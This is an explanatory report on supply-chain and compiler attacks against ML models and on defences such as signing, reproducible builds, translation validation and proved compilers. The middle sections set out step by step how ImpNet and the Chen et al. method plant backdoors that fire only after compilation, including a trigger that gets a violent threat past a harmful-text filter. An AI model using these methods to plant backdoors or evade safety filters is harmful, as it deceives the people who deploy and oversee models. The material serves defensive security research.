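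RE-MOAT caught all 31 test exploits without rules written for any of them. The exploits included the attacks by Zhu and colleagues, exploits for eight published vulnerabilities, and attacks through a Keras weakness that was not yet public. Digregorio and colleagues then loaded 77,974 files from Hugging Face. The tool flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all of them were malicious. They did things such as running system commands or giving an attacker remote control.

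The Hugging Face result is strong evidence that the tool raises few false alarms, but weaker evidence that it misses few attacks. The researchers inspected only the files that the tool flagged, and they did not run the models after loading them, so they would have missed an attack that waits for the first input. They also left out about 10,800 files with missing dependencies.

In a comparison on 334 files, RE-MOAT made no mistakes under the researchers' own definition of malicious. PyTorch's `weights_only` mode also caught every malicious file, but it rejected 117 of the 275 harmless ones, partly because it isn't designed to load complete models with their structure. ModelScan, a pattern-based scanner, missed 5 of the 59 malicious files and flagged 35 harmless ones. Under the labels of earlier researchers, however, RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80 malicious files, though 18 of these did little more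 than print a message, which shows that code ran without harming the machine.

An attacker who knows about RE-MOAT might write a model file that hides its malicious behaviour whenever it is being traced. RE-MOAT has no defence against this, although Digregorio and colleagues know of no model file that does it. A more basic limit is that RE-MOAT cannot detect poisoned weights. Matrix multiplication makes no system calls, so the altered stop-sign model would look exactly like a clean one.

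### What counts as source

The provider's trust in "the source" also covers far more code than anyone there is likely to read. The Debian Linux package of PyTorch 2.6.0 contains about 1.28 million lines of Python and 900,000 lines of C++, not counting its dependencies.

Attackers can get into this collection without changing the main project's source, so reviewing that source would not reveal the attack. Smith and Ingram recount that in late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package called `torchtriton` to PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. PyTorch's nightly test versions depended on a legitimate package of the same name in PyTorch's own registry. Python's installer gave priority to the PyPI copy, which collected usernames, environment variables and files from home directories and sent them to the attacker.

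Attackers can also target the machines that turn source into installable packages. Smith and Ingram cite misconfigurations in TensorFlow's automated build system that could have let an attacker publish malicious releases. PyTorch's developers guard against this by building each release on a fresh cloud machine that they give up afterwards. They also build releases from scratch, because someone could corrupt the shared cache that speeds up their everyday tests. They keep the upload credentials out of the repository's secret storage, which adds a manual step to each release. ONNX Core's developers sign their packages and accept responsibility for the integrity of what they publish, but not for vulnerabilities in the upstream code of indirect dependencies.

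An operator can enlarge the trusted base just by installing a package that contains a plugin. vLLM loads all the plugins of most kinds that it finds on the machine unless the operator restricts the list, but it loads plugins that add web addresses to the server only if the operator names them. Plugins that add addresses can also silently replace the behaviour of vLLM's own addresses, so vLLM's developers tell operators to treat these plugins as part of the server's trusted code.

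Code written by AI has the same place in the threat model as code written by people. In the Lean compression library that Gopinathan tested, AI agents had written both the verified code and the part that crashed, so knowing which parts had a proof was more useful than knowing who wrote them. AI authorship may still matter if a project accepts new code faster than its reviewers can read it.

### What a signature proves

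A user can at least check that a file is the one its developer released. The simplest check uses a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The expected hash must come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. According to Corgea's *ONNX Untrusted Model Repository Warnings Suppressed by silent=True in onnx.hub.load()*, ONNX's download function compared each model's hash with one stored in the same repository as the model. An attacker who ran the repository could therefore supply a model and a matching hash.

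A digital signature ties the fingerprint to a key that only the developer should have. Checking the signature requires hashing the whole file, which is slow for large models. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that an ordinary processor takes up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters. Operators may therefore check a file only once, after downloading it, and miss any later tampering with the stored copy.

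Sentry does the hashing on the GPU, as the model arrives in GPU memory. Conventional hashing goes through a file block by block, and each step needs the result of the previous one. Sentry uses two methods that allow thousands of blocks to proceed at once. A Merkle tree hashes every block separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one remains. Lattice hashing turns each block Mᵢ into a list of numbers h(Mᵢ) and adds the lists position by position:

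H = h(M₁) + h(M₂) + … + h(Mₖ) mod q

Here q is a fixed modulus, usually a power of two. The order of addition makes no difference, so each h(Mᵢ) must also include the block's position. Otherwise an attacker could swap two blocks without changing H. The developer signs the final fingerprint, and the user's GPU recomputes it and checks the signature. Gan and Ghodsi measured speedups of up to 269 times over checking models on the CPU.

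Gan and Ghodsi assume an attacker who can alter the model on its way to or from the hub, on the hub itself, or on the user's disk. They also assume that the signer, the user's verification software, and the system that links keys to identities are secure. If those assumptions hold and the hash is sound, a valid signature proves that the holder of the developer's key signed these exact weights, but not that the weights are harmless. A developer can sign a backdoored model, either knowingly or after training on poisoned data. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Sentry could expose that kind of tampering if it happened after signing, but if it happened earlier, the company would have signed the sabotaged model.

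A signature check on the GPU would normally come too late to protect the machine from a malicious pickle file, because the file runs its code while Python rebuilds the weights, before they reach the GPU. The provider would need to verify the file before opening it or use a format that can't call functions. The signature also covers only the model as its developer released it. A backdoor inserted during compilation would leave the signed weights unchanged, so the check would still succeed.

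## How can a trusted compiler change what a model does?

Customers get their answers from the program that the compiler makes out of the signed model. "We trust the compiler" combines three assumptions about that program:

- Nobody has altered the compiler to add behaviour that the source and the model lack.
- The compiler preserves the intended mathematics. If computers could calculate with exact real numbers, the compiled program and the original model would give the same answers.
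- The compiler preserves the exact floating-point result. On every input, the compiled program returns the same bits as the original model.

An honest compiler can violate the second assumption through a bug. ML compilers routinely violate the third by design, because they reorder arithmetic to speed up programs. None of the assumptions covers running time, so a compiler could meet all three and still produce variable-time code from source written to run in constant time.

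### A malicious compiler

Thompson (1984) explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that reading source code can't establish the first assumption. Thompson co-created Unix, whose C compiler was itself written in C, so each version compiled the next.

His first example of what this allows is harmless. A programmer who wants to add a symbol for the vertical tab writes its code number, 11, in the compiler's source and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with the new symbol, because the new binary already translates that symbol to 11. After that, the number exists only in the binary, and each compiler binary inserts it into the next one it compiles.

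An attacker can hide a backdoor in the same way:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler that recognises the source of Unix's login program and compiles it so that it also accepts a password known to the attacker.
2. The attacker adds a second piece of code, which recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both pieces into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the binary as the official compiler.
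4. The attacker deletes both pieces from the source.

Anyone who now reads the source of the login program or the compiler finds nothing wrong, but recompiling either one restores the backdoor. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. He added that an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode could carry the same attack, and that the attack is harder to detect at lower levels.

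Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *ImpNet*, built a malicious ML compiler. They changed the function in TVM that builds a model, so that it edits the computation graph just before TVM translates the graph into lower-level code. The edit adds a small detector next to the model. In effect, the compiled program computes

output = (1 − d) · f(x) + d · t

where f(x) is the model's normal answer to the input x, t is the answer the attacker wants, and d is 1 if the detector finds a secret trigger in x and 0 otherwise.

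The trigger is a pattern of repetition. In text, it can be the spacing between occurrences of the word "and". Seven occurrences with gaps of up to nine tokens allow 9⁷ patterns, or about 4.8 million. The pattern that Clifford and colleagues chose doesn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia. In their demonstration, a filter for harmful text passed a violent threat once the "and"s had the right spacing. The pattern also works with blank braille characters, which look like spaces in many typefaces. In an image, the trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels whose colour values differ by a single step, too little for a person to see. The patch has 300 colour values, which allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns.

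The backdoor worked on every triggered input and did not reduce accuracy on normal ones. The attacker changes neither the training data nor the weights, so checking them does not reveal it. Tests of the compiled model also miss it because the trigger almost never appears by chance. A defender who knew the style of the text trigger could perhaps try all 4.8 million patterns, but nobody could try all 2³⁰⁰ image patches. The defender could still inspect the compiled code, but when Clifford and colleagues decompiled an infected language model, the backdoor took up about 600 lines of a 12,000-line function. They consider it intractable to find without knowing the attack in advance.

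ImpNet is a proof of concept, and its attacker needs control of the compiler or at least of the part that serves one kind of hardware. Clifford and colleagues suggest three ways to get it:

- A user downloads a model that the attacker has already compiled.
- A user installs a compiler binary that nobody has checked against its source.
- The compiler's developers accept a new optimisation or hardware backend with the attack inside.

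Someone with a clean compiler can expose an attack by either of the first two routes by recompiling and comparing the results, as the hospitals in the Graphcore design would. That comparison fails against the third route because every official copy of the compiler inserts the same backdoor. The second route is realistic, since the malicious `torchtriton` package was disguised as PyTorch's GPU compiler, although it did not alter models.

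### Compilers with bugs

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three separate faults, one of them a bug in the XLA compiler for TPUs, Google's accelerator chips.

The bug affected how the runtime chooses each token. The runtime computes a probability for every candidate, keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.99, and picks one of these at random. Claude is too large for one chip, so sorting the candidates requires coordination between many chips. To save time, Anthropic used an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens and may make mistakes only among the least probable ones. The fault then came to light in stages:

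1. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the runtime occasionally dropped the most probable token, even at the setting that should always choose it. Engineers added a workaround.
2. They later found a cause. The model computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but XLA had converted some operations to 32 bits, the chip's native format. Operations at different precision could disagree about which token was the most probable. XLA has a setting that permits such conversions, and it is on by default, so this was expected behaviour.
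3. In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the precision problem, and removed the workaround.
4. The workaround had been hiding a second problem. With some model set-ups and batch sizes, the compiled top-k operation occasionally picked out entirely the wrong tokens.

The precision mismatch violated the third assumption, and the top-k bug violated the second. The top-k bug could remove the most probable token from the candidates, leaving the user with a less fitting word. Anthropic confirmed the problem for Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The postmortem gives no estimate of how many requests the compiler bug affected. Its figures, such as 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, are for a routing error.

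The bug was hard to find because its appearance depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic went back to the earlier code and then switched to an exact top-k operation, which is slightly less efficient.

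On a server with several customers, batch size depends on everyone's traffic, so the stranger's requests could determine whether the clinic's request runs into a bug that depends on batch size.

#### How many bugs there are

*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much more thorough search of the same compiler by Google's engineers. They generated random programs, tested operations from real production models, and had AI agents read the compiler's code, write tests and draft fixes. By November 2026 this had led to fixes for over 142 bugs, with another 103 under review. Most of the fixed bugs silently produced wrong numbers, partly because the engineers had steered the agents away from crashes. A test suite had missed all of these bugs, despite having nearly 200,000 cases and more than a million test runs when each case runs on every type of hardware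 it supports.

At least two of the bugs reached customers. In one case, the compiler saved a few bytes of memory by leaving out a record of which parts of an output the program had already visited. The program then overwrote partial sums instead of adding to them, and a customer's evaluation metrics dropped by a factor of 100. Google's tests had flagged the bug a few days earlier, but the fix wasn't ready. In the other case, a customer's search system silently lost about 30 percent of its top-ranked results.

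A third bug could matter more for security. It affected programs that write one value into an array at a position given as an 8-bit number. The compiler numbered the array's positions in 8 bits too, so the numbering restarted after 256 positions, and a write to position 5 also overwrote position 261. Cano and colleagues don't describe an attack that uses this bug. But if a runtime stored several customers' data in one array and wrote to it this way, one customer's data could overwrite another's, even though the source contained no indexing error.

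`torch.compile`, the compiler that vLLM uses by default, has similar problems. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 296 reports that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority over one year. In 57 of them (19.2 percent), the compiler produced a model that gave wrong outputs without a crash or warning. One such bug stopped the language model OLMo from training properly. The researchers then classified 116 confirmed bugs of this kind, most of which fall into six groups.

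| Where the error arises | Bugs out of 116 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing data in place | 25 | A program changes part of an array through a second name for it, but the original array keeps its old values |
| Generating low-level code | 23 | The generated code omits a special case and uses a less accurate formula |
| Breaking an operator into simpler ones | 21 | A negative axis number puts a new axis in the wrong position |
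| Extracting the graph from Python | 18 | The compiler removes a command that sets the random seed, as if it had no effect |
| Arranging arrays in memory | 14 | The compiler changes an array's layout without checking that the next operation can read it |
| Reusing a cached graph | 5 | A model that should return 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 on successive runs returns 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 |

Five existing testing tools together caught only 33.8 percent of the bugs in Li and colleagues' benchmark. Most of these tools compile a model and run it once, so they can't detect an error that appears on the fifth run. A new tool, which uses a language model to modify existing tests, found 23 more bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority.

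An ML compiler also relies on other compilers. For NVIDIA GPUs, `torch.compile` usually generates code for the Triton compiler, whose output then passes through NVIDIA's closed-source compiler, ptxas. Lebar (2026), in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, had AI models write a fuzzer for ptxas and never looked at the fuzzer's code. Within three days it had found 40 programs that ptxas compiled wrongly, and a week later about 80, although some probably share a cause. Lebar also spent more than $10,000 in an afternoon on AI agents that read the source of LLVM, which many other compilers build on. The agents reported hundreds of plausible bugs. One splits a memory write that must happen in a single step into two, so another part of the program could occasionally read half-written data.

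These numbers are a poor basis for ranking compilers, because they depend on how hard people searched for bugs. Nobody knows how many bugs remain or how often the known ones affect real models. The studies show that the second assumption is false for several widely used compilers on at least some programs, though they don't show an attacker exploiting any of the bugs. A provider can reasonably claim only that the compiler handles this particular model correctly, and that claim needs evidence.

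### How reordering changes a result

Some disputed results fall between the second and third assumptions. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) reports 25 bugs in TVM, PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, of which 15 were crashes and 10 were wrong results. One example uses softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The program adds these numbers and rounds the sum down to a whole number. The compiler replaces the sum with the constant 1.0, which is correct in exact arithmetic. But the computed sum may be slightly below 1, in which case the original program returns 0 and the compiled program still returns 1.

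The cause is that floating-point numbers have limited precision. A 32-bit float stores 23 binary digits after an implied leading 1, so it has 24 significant digits in all. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216. Just above that point it can represent only even numbers. The number 16,777,217 lies exactly halfway between two representable neighbours, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 16,777,216. The order of an addition and a subtraction can therefore change the answer:

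(16777216 + 1) − 16777216 = 16777216 − 16777216 = 0

(16777216 − 16777216) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

Suppose a model contains a unit that switches on when its input exceeds 0.5. The unit stays off with the first order and switches on with the second. A compiler that changed one order into the other would preserve the intended mathematics but reverse the model's decision.

In practice the differences are usually much smaller. Compilers change the order when they merge several operations into one or split a long sum between processor cores. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, measured the effect on image classifiers. Such a model gives each possible label a score and predicts the label with the highest one. If M is the original model and C the compiled one, there are three ways in which they might agree:

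- Semantic equivalence: M(x) = C(x) for every possible input x, so all the scores are identical.
- Decision equivalence: argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every possible input x, so the predicted label is always the same even if the scores differ.
- Observable decision equivalence: the predicted labels agree for every x in a finite set of test inputs.

Chen and colleagues compiled three models with `torch.compile`, TVM and ONNX Runtime, for an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, and tested each of the 18 combinations on 100 random images. The scores always differed somewhere, by at most about one millionth, but the predicted labels always agreed. The compilers therefore failed semantic equivalence but passed observable decision equivalence. Testing cannot establish decision equivalence, because there are far too many possible images to try.

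A security claim that relies on the third assumption would therefore have been based on something false in all 18 combinations. Ordinary testing is unlikely to catch this, because testers must tolerate small differences to avoid reporting harmless rounding as a bug.

### A backdoor that an honest compiler activates

Chen and colleagues then showed that an attacker can exploit these tiny differences. The attacker publishes a model that behaves well. A victim downloads and tests it, then compiles it with an official, unmodified compiler, and only the compiled model contains a working backdoor.

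The attacker has to turn a difference of a millionth into a different label. The method relies on an activation layer, a step in the model that can block values below some threshold and pass on values above it. It works as follows:

1. The attacker splits the model in two at its first activation layer.
2. The attacker designs a trigger, a small patch in the corner of an image, that pushes the outputs of the first part higher than any normal image does.
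3. The attacker runs normal and triggered images through the first part, both in its original form and compiled. The attacker then looks for a threshold that only the triggered images in the compiled version exceed, and builds it into the model.
4. The attacker trains the second part to give the attacker's label in that one case and the correct label in the other three.

The threshold plays the same role as the 0.5 in the arithmetic example. The original and compiled models compute slightly different values that fall on opposite sides of it, so the unit is off in the original model and on in the compiled one. The second part of the model was trained to react to whether the unit is on.

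The tests covered six image models with the same three compilers, on the same two types of hardware. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than random guessing. After compilation, it worked 100 percent of the time according to the abstract, and 96.6 to 100 percent of the time in the detailed results. On normal images, the original and compiled models' predictions matched at least 99.9 percent of the time, so a victim who compared them on ordinary test data would see almost no difference.

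Four published backdoor detectors (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean models. The trigger had no effect before compilation, so a clean scan at that stage reveals little about the compiled model. Scanning after compilation can be harder, since compiled models often lack the gradient functions that some detectors need.

The main experiments assume that the attacker knows which compiler the victim will use, which is plausible for a public compiler with default settings. When the victim used a different compiler or different hardware, success varied widely, although one model's backdoor worked in every combination tested. An attacker can also target a single setup. One version of the attack worked 99.8 percent of the time with `torch.compile` on a GPU but no better than chance in the other five setups, so a victim who tested the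 model with any other compiler would have missed it.

Fine-tuning weakens the attack considerably. The success rate fell from 100 percent to 24 and 18 percent on two models with ten labels. A clean model gave the attacker's label about 10 percent of the time. On a model with 100 labels, the rate fell to 5 percent, compared with 1 percent for a clean model. Chen and colleagues stress that the backdoor doesn't disappear completely, but an attacker could no longer rely on it.

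It is also unclear how well the attack would work on a chatbot, because none of the experiments involved a model that writes text. The attack succeeded 99 percent of the time on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, but in those tests the models only sorted text into categories. The largest of the six image models had about 21 million parameters.

#### Natural triggers in popular models

Chen and colleagues also looked for inputs on which compiling an untampered model changes its prediction. They used `torch.compile` on a GPU to compile 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. They adjusted ordinary photographs until the model's two highest scores were almost tied, then checked whether the compiled model chose a different label. If it did, they kept replacing the least important pixels with random values as long as the remaining pixels still changed the prediction at least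 80 percent of the time. They call the remaining pixels a natural trigger, and found one for 31 of the 100 models.

These 31 models don't have backdoors in the usual sense, because nobody planted the triggers and the search tested only for a switch between two nearly tied labels, not for a label of an attacker's choice. The triggers are also relatively large, so an attacker would need to control much of the image. Still, decision equivalence fails for these 31 models, and people can deliberately find images on which it fails. The other 69 models may have such inputs too, since the search used only 100 starting photographs and one compiler setting.

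#### The same weakness in hardware

The computed result also depends on the processor. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) ran the same code on two NVIDIA GPUs to compute a sum whose exact value is 1. The A100 returned about 0.99999994 and the H100 about 0.99999905, because NVIDIA's software selects a different matrix-multiplication kernel for each chip, and the kernels add the numbers in a different order.

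They used such differences to build image models that classify a chosen image correctly on one GPU and wrongly on another. First they adjusted the model until its two highest scores for that image were almost tied. Then they tried many small changes, such as reordering the weights or flipping five bits in them, until the two GPUs disagreed. This succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for nearly every pair of GPUs. The exception was a pair that returned identical bits for one of the models.

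This attack is narrower than the one that uses the compiler. The attacker must choose the exact images in advance, whereas Chen and colleagues' patch works on almost any image. The method also worked poorly with more than about four images per model. But the attack requires neither a malicious compiler nor a compiler bug. A provider who tests a downloaded model on a cheap GPU and serves customers from a more powerful one would be exposed even if both machines ran the same software.

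## Can trust in the compiler be reduced or removed?

A provider can defend against these failures in several ways, each of which removes something different from the trusted computing base. The least demanding removes only the person who ran the compiler, while the most demanding removes the compiler itself. In autumn 2026, three teams published results of the latter kind for ordinary processors. None of their proofs covers code that runs on a GPU, where most of a language model's arithmetic takes place.

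### Rebuilding and comparing

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source, compiler version and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. The hospitals in the Graphcore design rely on this when they recompile and compare the binaries, so they don't have to trust whoever ran the compiler.

Many builds fail to match for harmless reasons. A compiler may write the date into its output, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Some ML compilers also time several candidate kernels on the chip and keep the fastest, so the choice can change when the machine is busy. A provider who wants comparable builds has to save and reuse those choices, or turn the timing off and perhaps lose speed.

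Comparison doesn't help if everyone uses the same infected compiler, as in Thompson's attack. In 2005, David A. Wheeler described a defence called diverse double-compiling. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, a binary supposedly built by compiling the source s with A itself, and T is an unrelated compiler for the same language.

1. The tester compiles s with T. The result, B₁, has different bytes from A because T generates different code, but it should behave as s describes.
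2. The tester compiles s again, this time with B₁, and gets B₂.
3. The tester compares B₂ with A.

If A has no backdoor, then A and B₁ both do what s describes, so they must produce the same output from the same input, and B₂ matches A exactly. If A has a backdoor, B₂ lacks it, so the two differ. T can be slow, and it can even have its own backdoor, as long as that backdoor doesn't affect this test in the same way as A's.

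A match shows that A corresponds to its source. A bug or backdoor in the source itself would still be in A, although a reader of the source could now find it. The method also needs the source, s, and nobody outside NVIDIA has the source of ptxas.

### Testing against a reference

Tests can catch mistakes in the compiler's source. The provider runs the same inputs through the compiled model and a slow, simple reference version, then compares the outputs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes a way to build security software with AI coding agents, uses tests of this kind as a backup to proof. Cryptographic standards come with known answers, which the agent's code must reproduce byte for byte. Even these tests cover only specific inputs. Tests of a compiled model are weaker because they must allow small rounding differences.

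Some arithmetic shows how much a successful test is worth. Suppose the compiled model picks a different label on a fraction p of all inputs. The chance that n random test inputs all miss the problem is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 100, this chance falls to about 5 percent when p is 0.03. Chen and colleagues' compiled models agreed with the originals on 100 random images. At the usual 95 percent confidence, that result can't rule out a disagreement on 2 percent of such images. A million tests without a disagreement would lower the upper limit on the disagreement rate to about three in a million.

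The calculation assumes that customers' inputs resemble the test inputs, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who knows a backdoor's trigger.

### Checking each compilation

In translation validation, a separate program called a validator compares the compiler's input with its output after every run. If S is the source program and C the compiled one, a sound validator satisfies

validate(S, C) = accept ⇒ C does what S does, on every input

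If the provider uses only compiler output that a validator has accepted, it doesn't have to trust the compiler, which can be buggy or even malicious. The validator replaces the compiler in the trusted base. It can be much simpler than an optimising compiler because it only has to check a program, not find a fast one.

A validator would catch the XLA bug that mixed up positions 5 and 261. The source writes a value v at position p of an array, where p is an 8-bit number. For each position i, the output should be v if i = p and the old value otherwise. The compiled program instead tested whether i mod 256 = p. A validator would pass both conditions to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical constraints, to find any i and p on which they disagree. The solver would return something like i = 261 and p = 5, and the validator would reject the compilation.

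The original proof of seL4 covered its C code and assumed that the GCC compiler was correct. In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein used translation validation to check GCC's output against the meaning of the C code, which extended the proof to the binary for most of the system.

A validator may also reject a correct compilation that it can't prove is correct. The provider then has to turn off an optimisation or improve the validator.

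A harder problem for ML compilers is deciding what "does what S does" should mean. If the validator requires identical bits, it will reject the reordering that makes compiled models fast. If it accepts every change that is valid for exact real numbers, it will accept replacing a softmax sum with 1.0, as well as the honest compilations that activate Chen and colleagues' backdoor.

### Proving the compiler once

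A proved compiler comes with a theorem about every program it can compile, so nobody has to check each run. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote and verified in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq. Its theorem has roughly this form:

compile(S) = C ⇒ everything C can do is something S permits

The theorem applies only if S avoids operations that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array.

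There is good evidence that such proofs work. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on randomly generated programs, and every compiler produced wrong results for some of them. The bugs they found in CompCert were in parts that had no proof. After about six processor-years of testing, they had found none in its verified optimisation stages.

CompCert produces code for CPUs, not GPUs, and keeps floating-point operations in the order the programmer wrote. An ML compiler that kept this order would lose much of its speed advantage. The proof covers CompCert as written in Rocq. To run CompCert, its developers translate the Rocq code into OCaml and compile that with the ordinary OCaml compiler, which must still be trusted.

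### TorchLean: one meaning for the model

A proof about a neural network may not apply to the network that a server runs. Developers usually export a PyTorch model to a format such as ONNX and run a verifier on the exported file. If the export changes how the model pads its input, for example, the verifier proves a property of a slightly different model. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a framework in Lean that uses the same definition of the model to run it and to reason about it.

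A developer writes the model in a style close to PyTorch's, and TorchLean translates it into a computation graph. Each node has a tag, such as "linear" or "softmax", and a definition in Lean gives each tag's mathematical meaning. An array's shape is part of its type, so Lean rejects a program that feeds an array of the wrong shape into a layer.

The notation ⟦G⟧ stands for the function that a graph G computes. TorchLean can evaluate the same graph with different kinds of numbers. For example, suppose a graph with two nodes computes max(0, 2x − y). With ordinary numbers, x = 0.5 and y = 0.1 give 0.9. With intervals, x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0 and 0.2 give a result between 0.6 and 1.2. The interval calculation proves that the output stays within those bounds for every input in the region.

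The step from the developer's program to the graph is where a compiler bug could enter. For a program p with weights θ that lowers to a graph G with stored weights P, George and colleagues want

p ⇓ (G, P) ⇒ eval(p, θ, x) = ⟦G⟧(P, x)

Running the program on x should give the value that the graph's mathematical meaning assigns to x. The paper calls this the "intended correspondence" and limits it to the operations that TorchLean supports. This wording is weaker than that of the paper's result about derivatives, which is stated as a theorem. The lowering is also a modest kind of compilation, since it produces a graph to reason about, whereas `torch.compile` produces fast kernels.

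#### Untrusted solvers and checked certificates

The best tools for proving properties of neural networks are large programs that run outside Lean. TorchLean treats them as producers of certificates, which are data that make a claim easy to check. Somebody who claims that 8,051 isn't prime can supply the certificate 83 × 97. Finding the factors takes work, but anyone can multiply them, and it doesn't matter who found them or how. TorchLean's certificates contain bounds on the values inside a network. For a property Φ and a certificate C, the aim is

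checkCert(G, Φ, C) = true ⇒ Φ(⟦G⟧)

The solver, the compiler that built it and the GPU it ran on no longer need to be trusted. If any of them introduces an error, the checker should reject the certificate.

George and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier for handwritten digits, with images of 8 by 8 pixels. The classifier labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly (97 percent). Lean certified 318 of the 360 (88 percent) as robust, which means that no change of up to 0.02 in each of the 64 values can alter the label. For a linear classifier, the worst case has a simple formula. If s is the score of a label and w its list of weights, the lead of the correct label c over another label j can shrink to

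(s_c − s_j) − 0.02 · Σᵢ |w_cᵢ − w_jᵢ|

and the label is safe if this stays above zero for every j. Checking one image took 0.032 milliseconds on average. The result concerns a very small model, and George and colleagues present it as a demonstration of the method.

Networks with several layers are harder because bounds grow looser at each layer. Plain interval arithmetic doesn't track how values depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, it puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. CROWN avoids some of this loss by keeping each bound as a linear function of earlier values, and α-CROWN also tunes those functions. George and colleagues compared the methods on 30 robustness problems for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

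| Where the bounds came from | Method | Problems proved safe, out of 30 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Intervals | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | CROWN | 6 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | CROWN with tuning | 6 | 14.21 s |
| External solver on a CPU | α-CROWN | 13 | 8.39 s |
| External solver on a GPU | α-CROWN | 13 | 7.67 s |

The external solver reported safety for 13 problems, but only 6 have a result checked by Lean. The other 7 don't count as TorchLean results until Lean replays the solver's certificates. The gap isn't due to the GPU, since the same solver also reported 13 as safe on a CPU.

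Even the 6 checked results require some trust. A Python script converts each network and its property into a form that Lean can read, so an error in the script would lead Lean to check the wrong problem. The runs also used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, whose inner workings the proof checker cannot inspect. TorchLean includes a bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic that the proof checker can reason about, but it is slow. In an experiment with a neural controller, one refinement stage took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with this model, roughly 80,000 times as long.

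#### GPU code as an assumption

TorchLean can call GPU kernels written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system. Lean knows what each kernel is supposed to compute, but not what the kernel does. For an operation τ, George and colleagues require

native_τ(x) ≈ ⟦τ⟧_Float32(x)

under stated conditions that include the arrays' memory layout, the rounding mode and the order in which the kernel adds numbers. Where they only test this agreement, TorchLean records it as an assumption. A provider who proved a property of a model in TorchLean and then served the model on GPUs would still be trusting the CUDA compiler, NVIDIA's libraries and the chip, but would at least have a list of the operations for which that trust matters.

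### Proofs about machine code

A team can avoid the compiler question by proving properties of the compiler's output. The team writes a mathematical model of the processor that defines how each instruction changes the registers and memory. It then proves a statement of the form

for every starting state s: Pre(s) ⇒ Post(run(code, s))

Here "code" is the actual sequence of bytes, Pre describes the permitted starting states, and Post is the property that must hold when the program runs from those states. The theorem doesn't refer to the source or the compiler, so proving it doesn't require trusting the compiler.

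A proof about source code doesn't remove the need to trust the compiler. The Beneficial AI Foundation, for example, verifies a widely used cryptographic library by translating its Rust code into Lean with a tool called Aeneas. The library's users have to trust Lean's proof checker, Aeneas, and the Rust compiler, which turns the verified source into the program that runs.

AWS Labs' *AWS LibCrypto Formal Verification* contains proofs about parts of Amazon's cryptographic library, some for C code and others for x86 and ARM machine code. Such proofs used to take experts years, which limited them to small and important pieces of code. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had written proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

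EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that those proofs cover 239 entry points already used by existing fuzz tests. They show that the program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 MB. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs' total length at about 180 million lines, and a binary of 18,000 instructions takes about 600,000. The binaries are for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set, whereas most servers use x86 or ARM.

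#### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, announced on 10 November 2026, proves more than the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied it to libsignal, the core library of the encrypted messaging app Signal. They describe their proofs as the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

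An AI agent guided by people first wrote Lean specifications of what Signal should guarantee, and humans reviewed every one, as VPNLab.io reports in *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026). The team compiled the library with the standard Rust compiler for 64-bit ARM processors running Linux. Other agents then wrote the proofs, which counted only if Lean's proof checker accepted them as proofs of the approved specification.

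The ten theorems cover one-to-one chats. One property is forward secrecy, which means a key stolen today doesn't reveal earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which restores protection after someone has temporarily broken into a device. The project took four weeks.

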